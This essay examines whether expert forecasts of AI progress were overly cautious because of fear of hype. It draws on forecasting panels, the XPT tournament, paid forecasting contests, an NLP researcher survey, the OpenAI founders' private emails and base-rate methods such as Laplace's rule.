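Todd's review covers a broader range of forecasters, including superforecasters and members of the public. In or after August 2025, Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other predictions on the panel. Models reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The young enthusiasts in Epoch AI's review had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and they made their forecasts earlier than Todd. So a better forecast was possible with the information available, although the enthusiasts may have been lucky, given how far off they were on Cybench.

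Other forecasts on the panel were also too low. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was again well above the average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. It reached that level in April.

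Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as furthest off, AI experts in between, and company leaders as closest. Only company leaders expected faster progress than occurred. As a rule of thumb, he says that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. But the ranking covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and the order might reverse in a period when AI stalled.

Todd attributes part of his own error to misjudging how scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a model that goes from 2% to 4% in some period should go from 10% to 20% in a similar one. Todd had tended to expect a rise from 10% to 12%. A forecaster could make this mistake even without caring what colleagues think.

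### Revenue and the wider economy

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have clearly been too low. The 421 people in Epoch AI's review expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey organizers had given them an outdated starting figure, but that accounts for only part of the gap. The fastest growth that many of them assumed was a tripling in a year, which would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

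Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd may have erred in the other direction by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

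Predictions about society as a whole don't show the same pattern. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Epoch AI's respondents overestimated the public's reaction to the technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

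### What the record can settle

The evidence that forecasts were too conservative is strongest for hard mathematics, where experts were wrong by decades, and for revenue, where even enthusiasts were wrong by a factor of two. Forecasts in the 2022 survey were also clearly too conservative about language tasks, but by less. The evidence on the short-range milestones in the 2016 survey is mixed, and if anything it favours Alexander's view that the respondents did well.

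Metaculus and most of the forecasters Todd reviewed made benchmark forecasts that were too low, but the bolder group in Epoch AI's review made some that were too high and some that were too low. The wider economic forecasts show no general bias toward caution.

It is too early to judge the HLMI forecasts. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and the year passed without it, as they would have expected. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, which shows that researchers came to think the 2022 forecast was too late, but the new date could also be wrong.

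Such judgments can change quickly, as they did for one bold forecast, the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described in the scenario. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used new estimates from the evaluation group METR to argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than forecast in the scenario. On that measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario.

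Lifland and colleagues all now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In a 2016 survey, respondents who named dates gave a 50% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job by 2066.

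## Were forecasts bolder where reputation was not at stake?

A researcher who published an early date for human-level AI risked ridicule from colleagues. People outside the field did not face this risk, and researchers faced less of it in private emails or in surveys that did not publish their answers by name. If fear of being accused of hype made published forecasts more cautious, forecasts made in these safer settings should have been bolder. They should also have been more accurate, since AI then progressed faster than most people expected.

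### Outsiders in a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four months the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments.

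By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
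| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the AI experts on every question. The superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Since the superforecasters worked outside AI, fear of the field's disapproval can't have directly lowered their forecasts.

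The tournament's climate questions suggest that the superforecasters were cautious partly because they had learned to expect little change. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters predicted less technological change than the experts in both climate and AI, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Forecasters who have learned from hundreds of questions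 that the world usually changes little will do badly on the parts of it that change a lot.

The superforecasters may still have picked up their caution from AI researchers. Hadshar's list of the teams' arguments for later dates includes the poor record of forecasts of advanced AI and the failed predictions of Ray Kurzweil and others. People outside the field evidently knew about its failed promises. But the teams also gave technical reasons, such as a possible shortage of training data and the chance that making models bigger would stop improving them. The list doesn't show how much weight anyone gave each argument.

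If the superforecasters were simply following the insiders, their forecasts should have moved toward those of the AI experts they met in the tournament. The experts' median date for "advanced AI" was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews and quickly learn a difficult video game. Researchers surveyed the same summer also gave 2060 as the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, though HLMI is a much harder target. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views on the threats the tournament covered. On the date of advanced AI, the superforecasters apparently listened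 mostly to each other, since the spread of their answers shrank by 38% while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%.

The tournament is an imperfect test for two reasons. First, only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and people who join a tournament about existential risk may take fast progress more seriously than the average researcher does. Second, the answers depended heavily on wording, as they had in the surveys. In a follow-up questionnaire between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI would exist by 2070, and 23 AI experts gave 20%. About 26% of the superforecasters put that chance at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years.

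Vague wording and small samples don't matter much for the benchmark questions, which were precisely worded and answered by many superforecasters. The results show that a group with no standing in AI to lose can still badly underestimate it. This doesn't establish that the insiders were candid, because they could have held back some of what they expected and still been more accurate than a group that knew less.

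### Forecasts for money

The year before the tournament, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. In August 2021 the best program solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark from Steinhardt's research group. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On the MMLU benchmark they expected 57.1%, and the best program scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them.

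The mathematics result came from one system, Minerva, which its developers announced on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too bold. But they had also forecast that programs would not pass 50% until June 2025, which was three years too late.

The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about one of Steinhardt's benchmarks, which tested how well programs recognise images altered to fool them. They expected the best program to score 70.4%, and it scored 66.6%. If these outsiders had feared sounding excited, they would presumably have been cautious about this benchmark too.

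Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000, spread over four years and 60 or 70 people, so a typical participant could expect about $20 per question. The website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety's forecasters, who had no such limits, gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be below the level Minerva reached in 2022.

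Steinhardt thought his colleagues would have made even less accurate forecasts. The forecast of more than 50% by 2025 had surprised him, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was too far beyond what programs could do. But none of these researchers had recorded a numerical forecast, so he invited them to.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares their results with those of other forecasters. By the end of June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the best score on MMLU was a little above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. He ranked the AI experts from the 2022 tournament next, then its superforecasters, and put the Hypermind forecasters last because the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

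This reversed his impression from the year before, when he had thought the experts were more cautious than the paid forecasters. He suggested that experts who bother to register a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right. He also thought effort mattered. The earlier expert "forecasts" had come from hallway conversations, while the later ones were formal predictions with a little money attached.

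On a simple version of the fear-of-hype explanation, forecasts made in hallway conversations should have been bolder than formal ones, because they weren't published. By Steinhardt's account, they were more cautious. That doesn't rule out social pressure, since a researcher who made a bold forecast to colleagues would meet the eye-rolling that Shane Legg remembered. The formal forecasts were also made later, when Minerva had just made fast progress hard to ignore. The superforecasters' first-round answers in the tournament show how much this news mattered. They gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because many of them hadn't heard about Minerva in time.

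A commenter on Steinhardt's article described withholding a forecast for a reason unrelated to ridicule. The commenter had taken part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament, but skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI released it. Another commenter pointed out that employees and early testers must keep such results secret. Contracts therefore kept some of the best-informed people in the field out of the forecasts. Their absence would make the record look too cautious, just as selective silence from fear would, and it probably became more common as companies took over the leading research.

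### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 people who work on natural language processing (NLP). The survey asked for their own opinions and then asked them to guess everyone else's, so it comes closer than outsiders' forecasts to showing whether insiders were hiding anything. Samuel Bowman, who had complained about underclaiming the year before, helped to run it.

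One statement concerned scaling, which means training the same kinds of model with more data and computing power. Respondents judged whether scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough, with the resources that could exist this century, to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would, which was the largest gap in the survey.

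If researchers were hiding a belief in scaling, a survey should find more believers than their colleagues expected. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers believed in scaling and 20 of those 40 kept quiet. Their colleagues would hear from 80 people, 20 of them believers, and would guess that about 25% of researchers believed in it. A survey of all 100 would find 40%. Michael and colleagues instead found far fewer believers than people expected. They suggest that public discussion of scaling didn't reflect what the research community believed.

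People who did believe in scaling also had less reason to hide it if they thought nearly half of their colleagues agreed with them. They could still have faced a hostile reviewer from the other half, but they wouldn't have seen themselves as part of a "lunatic fringe".

Views about AGI showed no such gap. About 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent work with large models was a significant step toward it. Respondents guessed a similar split, so they knew the subject divided them. On the related question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51% said yes, and the average guess was 49%.

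Most of the opinions whose popularity respondents underestimated were sceptical. Two thirds of respondents thought that most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than people had guessed. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 61% thought that linguistics or cognitive science would probably inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030. Respondents had underestimated support for these views by 12 to 19 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's scientific standards may be less likely to speak up in public. If people in NLP were keeping opinions to themselves in 2022, they seem more likely to have been hiding doubts about the fashionable approach than enthusiasm for it.

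The survey also asked about an "NLP winter", in which funding and job opportunities would fall by at least half from their peak. About 30% expected one within ten years, though only 7% agreed more than weakly, and 62% expected one within thirty. The idea of another winter was therefore familiar to this generation, but it isn't clear that they feared hype would cause it. Some respondents thought NLP would merge with the rest of AI, and others may have expected a few rich companies to take over the work.

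This survey is the best evidence against the idea that many researchers privately held bolder views than they expressed in public, but it covers only part of the question. The 327 respondents were roughly 5% of the about 6,300 people who had published enough to qualify. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the main professional association. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people argued loudly about scaling, and this may have led them to overestimate how many people believed in it. Only 22% worked in industry, so the survey would have missed many researchers who had already left universities for companies where talk of AGI was welcome.

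The statement about scaling was also extreme. A researcher could have expected AGI by 2035 and still disagreed, because they thought it would take one new idea or because "practically any important problem" sounded too sweeping. The survey didn't define AGI and had no question about when it would arrive. People could therefore have known exactly how many colleagues took AGI seriously without knowing how soon those colleagues expected it. The survey also took place in 2022, after GPT-3, so it can't show what a similar group would have been hiding in 2012.

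### The OpenAI founders in private

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made some of OpenAI's private correspondence public, and the company published further messages in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts these messages in order, so readers can compare what a few of the people involved said in private with what they said in public.

OpenAI's public launch statement, in December 2015, gave no date for human-level AI. The text republished by the Future of Life Institute explains that AI's "surprising history" made such a date hard to predict. Three weeks earlier, Greg Brockman, one of the founders, had sent Musk a draft. He wanted the message to appeal to researchers, or at least those he hoped to hire. He added that he didn't want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. The exchange contains no evidence that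 he removed an early date to look respectable.

Later that December, Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, asked Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, whether AI was a threat. Karpathy replied that when Musk talked about the future he meant "tens or hundreds of years from now", not five or ten. Karpathy gave no date for human-level AI, but he expected good progress toward the abilities of the human brain over several decades.

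Two months later, Musk wrote to his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would likely pass 10%. He didn't define the phrase, though he presumably meant something like human-level AI. This is far bolder than the view Karpathy had described, but Karpathy was describing someone he had only begun to work with, and was perhaps trying to calm an interviewer. Musk also wrote in the email that he found it better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so he gave the number partly to create urgency.

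Ilya Sutskever, the scientist among them with the most reputation to lose among other researchers, replied the same day and was more cautious than Musk. He wrote that solving the problem of how machines form concepts would not be enough. Machines also had to learn without labelled examples, transfer what they learned to new tasks and keep learning over a lifetime, and they were doing "pretty badly with language". He wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He gave no date, though few colleagues would have mocked him for an early one in that setting.

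By July 2017 he had become much bolder. In a private email to Musk and Brockman, he argued that neural networks had always been the right approach and had only needed modern hardware, which he expected to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Within three years, he wrote, robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and programs should consistently win programming competitions. In as little as four years, overnight experiments would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He allowed another two to four years of experiments to find that algorithm, which puts the earliest date at about 2023 to 2025.

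Sutskever also took early AGI seriously in public, but he gave no numerical forecast. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he told a conference in November 2018 that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that near-term AGI "should be taken as a serious possibility". He cited published results, such as the fall in errors on a well-known image test from 26% to 3.1%, and a more than 300,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. He offered no guarantee, and he did not mention that he had once written of a chance of AGI within six to eight years.

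Sutskever seems to have withheld some dates from the conference rather than shaded his forecasts, since he didn't give it a late date that he disbelieved. He may also have become less confident in the sixteen months between the email and the talk, because some of his private predictions had already gone wrong. In the 2017 email he promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of images altered to fool programs. In June 2022 the best program still got a third of such images wrong on the benchmark in Steinhardt's contest. Robotics wasn't solved by 2020 either. Publishing the whole list would have made the record bolder but no more accurate.

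The private emails were also written to a potential funder. Sutskever followed his forecast immediately with a request to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. In January 2018, when Musk thought the laboratory was failing, Brockman replied that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people" that AGI could really happen within ten years, and that those people wanted to donate and to invest. The founders were giving early dates to potential funders while the company's public documents gave none. A funder is a different audience from a reviewer, and someone writing to a funder may exaggerate what they believe.

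Other messages are harder to explain as salesmanship. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who passed news to Musk, reported that OpenAI's rapid progress at the video game Dota was making people inside the company worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. In September 2017, while negotiating over who would control AGI if the company built it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean because it had seemed "so hubristic". Although they had founded a laboratory to build AGI, they had apparently found it embarrassing to plan for success, and this affected what they thought about as well as what they said.

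In the same message they compared their mistake with that of AI experts who dismissed safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Sutskever knew many of those experts well and thought they were sincere.

The archive covers a handful of people, and the parties to a lawsuit chose much of what is in it. It shows that some insiders gave bolder forecasts in private than in public during the 2010s. But they were founders raising money, and they had already decided to risk ridicule for working on AGI. Showing that fear of hype made expert forecasts cautious would require evidence of the same pattern among the ordinary researchers who filled in surveys and wrote reports, and their emails are still private.

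### Region, seniority and employer

If the penalty for bold forecasts varied from place to place, forecasts should be more cautious where it was higher. The biggest difference that Grace and colleagues found in their 2016 survey was between researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America, whose forecasts were more than 40 years apart. They note that this gap was much larger than the difference between their survey's median and that of a survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, which sampled different experts.

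A stronger memory of the winters in North America could explain the regional difference, but language researchers' answers in 2022 don't fit that idea well. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Europe's scepticism could also be attributed to the winters, because Britain had the most famous funding cut of the 1970s, but by that reasoning almost any regional difference would count as support. Regions also differ in many other ways, including what students learn about the mind and which companies hire them. The survey had too few respondents in Asia to repeat the earlier comparison.

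The 2016 survey found no clear relationship between researchers' seniority and the dates they forecast for HLMI, which gives the explanation little support. Junior researchers' fear for their careers and older researchers' memories of the winters could have made both groups similarly cautious, but it's simpler to suppose that neither mattered much on a confidential form.

Forecasts differ more between employers. Staff at OpenAI, where bold forecasts carried no penalty, tended to bet on earlier dates for AGI than the typical survey respondent gave. But OpenAI recruited people by telling them it would build AGI, so those who thought this absurd mostly didn't apply. Views also differed by sector in the language researchers' survey, where 82% of academics thought private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Separating an employer's effect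 on forecasters from the kind of people it attracts would require following people as they moved from universities to companies and checking whether their dates changed.

### Why the date moved in 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier. In that period ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly adopted much earlier dates. The releases gave researchers new evidence, but Hinton and Bengio's shift also made an early date respectable, so the change might show researchers finally admitting what they had long believed.

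At first sight, the pattern supports the second reading. The dates for narrower milestones moved by only one year on average, and a relaxed norm should mainly affect the HLMI answers, because predicting human-level AI sounds more like hype than predicting that a robot will fold laundry.

The comparison looks different when it is made in waiting times. A calendar date can stay still while the wait gets shorter. The figures that Grace and colleagues published give these waits:

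| Milestone | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

More than a year passed between the surveys, so if the forecast dates for the narrower milestones moved one year closer, the average wait for them fell by a little over two years. Scott Alexander suspected that respondents tended to choose a wait of about six years for a moderately hard problem, and two years is a third of that. On this rough estimate, respondents cut their waits by similar proportions for harmless and embarrassing milestones, as one would expect if they had concluded that AI was moving faster in general. This is weaker evidence for a taboo that had applied only to human-level AI.

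The calculation can't settle the question. The changes varied a lot around the average, and 11 of the narrower dates moved later. Also, people who pick a number that sounds about right might cut every answer by a third without having thought about any of them.

Neither survey published answers under respondents' names, which is another reason to doubt that researchers were merely admitting what they already believed. If they had understated their expectations in public but answered questionnaires honestly, a change in what was safe to say in public would not have changed their questionnaire answers. A relaxed norm could have produced the shift only if respondents had also understated their expectations on the questionnaires, or if they changed their real opinions after hearing Hinton and Bengio.

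The last possibility is quite likely but hard to classify. When two of the most respected people in a field change their minds, a colleague has good reason to reconsider, and may also feel permission to take an idea seriously for the first time. Brockman and Sutskever's remark about hubris suggests that this permission can matter even to someone who isn't hiding a view.

Different people answered in 2022 and 2023, so the surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds. A separate team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. It would have been very useful to do the same around the release of ChatGPT and ask respondents whether they had previously expected an early date without saying so.

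### After early dates became respectable

By 2025 an AI researcher could predict AGI within five years without surprising anyone. If fear of ridicule had been the main reason experts' forecasts were too cautious, their errors should have shrunk once that fear faded.

The evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the young enthusiasts' median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the results. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, most experts' forecasts were too low when Benjamin Todd scored them in October 2026. Both groups made their forecasts at around the same time and in the same climate of opinion, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how they reasoned.

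Forecasts of early dates still drew some scorn in 2025, as when Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. People can also stay cautious out of habit after the penalty for boldness is gone. But the experts kept underestimating AI while the leaders of the largest AI companies were publicly forecasting early dates and raising billions of dollars. Whatever caused those later errors could also have caused much of the earlier ones.

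### The comparisons nobody seems to have made

The most direct test would be to ask a few hundred AI researchers for dates for the same AI milestones, and tell a random half that their answers would appear under their names. If the named half gave later dates, the difference would measure shading. If more of the named half declined to answer, and the anonymous half gave more early dates, that would measure selective silence. The test is cheap, but nobody seems to have run it in the years when ridicule was strongest.

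A survey could also apply the method of Michael et al. to dates by asking respondents what year they expect HLMI, what they think their colleagues' median is, and what is the earliest year they would be comfortable defending in a conference talk. A large gap between the year they expect and the year they would defend would be good evidence of pressure, even if their guesses about colleagues were accurate.

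*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Those records would show who is most accurate. To find out why, the organisers would also have to vary the conditions, for example by paying some researchers for accuracy and asking others for a quick opinion. They could then test Steinhardt's guess that his colleagues were careless in the hallway and careful on paper against the possibility that they were embarrassed.

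Running these experiments now would not show what researchers were willing to say in 2012. If the norm of caution has weakened since then, the gap between named and anonymous answers will be smaller or absent. Evidence about the 2010s would have to come from documents written at the time, and the OpenAI emails are a poor substitute for the most important ones, such as a university department's draft grant applications. Comparing those drafts with the submitted versions would show whether anyone had written an early date and then removed it.

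## Was the caution a reasonable inference from past failures?

A researcher who lived through the collapse of the late 1980s could have learned both that bold forecasts get people into trouble and that they are usually wrong. Yann LeCun seems to have learned both lessons. In 2015 he blamed AI winters on people who had claimed too much, and in 2014 he had given a reason for doubt that didn't depend on anyone's reputation.

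In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked LeCun, who had just taken charge of Facebook's AI laboratory, how far AI would go. LeCun said that researchers who find a new set of techniques feel as if they are driving on a highway and nothing can stop them before they arrive. In reality, he said, they are in thick fog, and the highway is "a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end". He named five methods that had gone through wild optimism and then a backlash: perceptrons (the simple neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s), rule-based systems, neural nets, and two statistical techniques called graphical models and support vector machines. Deep learning, his own method, might go through the same cycle.

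The argument is good. If all five methods began with fast progress, then fast progress is weak evidence that the sixth will reach human-level intelligence. LeCun still thought it was "clearly a matter of time" before machines rivaled human intelligence, but he didn't trust anyone's estimate of how long that would take.

He has also kept to this view since forecasting early dates became respectable. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026. That October he told an audience in Seoul that such models do very well at programming and mathematics, but that the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports his example that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself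 everywhere. LeCun now has a company that builds such systems, so he isn't a neutral judge. But fear of being accused of hype can hardly explain why he still holds the view.

### Why progress could look bigger than it was

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) blamed four mistakes for the repeated disappointments in AI.

One mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find hard is hard for machines too. Researchers also mislead themselves by naming programs and tests after human abilities. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without being able to read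 in any general sense. Many also assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer with the brain's processing power would need only the right software.

Her point about hard and easy tasks has held up very well. She listed complex mathematics among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines, and everyday perception and movement among the hardest. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were decades too late for mathematics and slightly too early for folding laundry, so they would have done better by taking her point more seriously. Her warning about first steps has held up less well. The year before ChatGPT came out, she counted conversational companions among the promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected.

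Mitchell also cited the surveys of researchers, with their median dates between 2040 and 2060, as examples of a new round of optimism. Supporters of the fear-of-hype explanation attribute the same dates to caution. Mitchell evidently thought her colleagues were too bold, and she gave her reasons at length under her own name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was publicly predicting less progress than she privately expected.

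### The record of past forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and reduced each to a single year. The forecasts often differed by fifty years, and about a third put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever received that feedback on a date for human-level AI. They also distinguished work that needs only money and effort, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, even though they know what the problem is, and AI researchers didn't know which ideas were missing.

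The paper's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than whether the forecaster was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. In Armstrong's recount, 27% of AI researchers' forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. AI researchers were therefore more cautious than the other two groups, though the numbers are small and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

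But a record of bad forecasts is mainly a reason to be less certain. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh call for greater uncertainty in all types of predictions. Someone who had learned only that experts can't predict when AGI will arrive should have given more weight to very early dates as well as very late ones. To justify a later date, a forecaster needs some reason to think that forecasts tend to be too early.

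### Sixty years without success

A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provides such a reason. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance of success, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After N years of failure, the rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance of success in the next year.

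AI research began in 1956, so by 2016 it had gone 60 years without producing human-level AI. The chance of failing again in the next year was 61/62, in the year after that 62/63, and so on. Multiplying these for 20 years cancels almost everything:

61/62 × 62/63 × … × 80/81 = 61/81

The chance of success within 20 years was therefore 1 − 61/81, or about 25%. The chance of continued failure drops to one half after 61 years, so the median date is 2077.

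That is 16 years later than the median date in the 2016 survey. Someone who knew only that sixty years of work hadn't produced AI could honestly have given a more cautious forecast than the researchers did. This doesn't prove that the researchers reasoned from the record, but it shows that fear isn't the only possible explanation for how late their dates were.

The rule also predicts a later date the longer failure continues. In 1986, after 30 years of failure, it would have given a median of 2017. By 2016, the median would have been 2077, 60 years later. A forecaster who sincerely followed the rule would have seemed to keep putting off the date.

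### When to start counting, and what to count

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The table applies Laplace's rule in 2016 to several versions of the record.

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of success within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1800 | 8% | 217 years |
| Years since 1956 | 25% | 61 years |
| Decades since 1956 | 22% | 70 years |
| Years since 2000 | 54% | 17 years |
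| Years since 2012 | 80% | 5 years |
| Research effort since 1956, if the total doubles every ten years | 75% | 10 years |

Each starting date has some justification. People have been trying to automate work since the industrial revolution. By one estimate, it first became possible around 2000 to buy roughly the computing power of a human brain for a billion dollars. In 2012 deep learning made its breakthrough in image recognition. But a forecaster who started counting in 2012 would have expected human-level AI by 2021, which was far too early.

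The choice between years and decades makes little difference here, though it can matter when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next ten years if the record is counted as one decade, and 48% if it is counted as ten years. Their corrected formula doesn't depend on the unit. For AI in 2016 it gives 1 − 1/(1 + 20/60), or 25%.

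Counting effort instead of time changes the estimate much more. If the total amount of research doubles every ten years, researchers will do as much work in the next decade as in the whole history of the field, so the next decade should count as much as all the previous ones combined. One could also count methods, as LeCun did. After five methods have failed, the rule gives the sixth a 1 in 7 chance of reaching human-level AI.

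### Davidson's repair

A worse problem is that Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more optimistic than Herbert Simon's forecasts. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, replaced the 50% with a figure based on other ambitious technologies. He thought the chance of developing AGI in the first year of research should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and used 1 in 300 as his central figure.

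If the yearly chance of success starts at 1 in 300, sixty years of failure lower it only to 1 in 360. The chance of success between 2016 and 2036 is then about 5%, far below Laplace's 25%, but almost all of that caution comes from the initial assumption that such projects take a long time, rather than from the failures. Someone who initially expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be surprised by sixty years without it, and so should learn little from them.

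Davidson also concluded that the failure to develop AGI so far is "not strong evidence" for a low chance by 2036. To go below about 5%, a forecaster would need either to have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or to have some other evidence about how far away it was.

He then tried other ways of counting. Counting calendar years gave a central estimate of 4% for AGI by 2036. Counting growth in research effort raised it to 8%, and counting growth in the computation used to train the largest systems raised it to 15%. He weighed these together and arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems already were, which many people consider the most important evidence.

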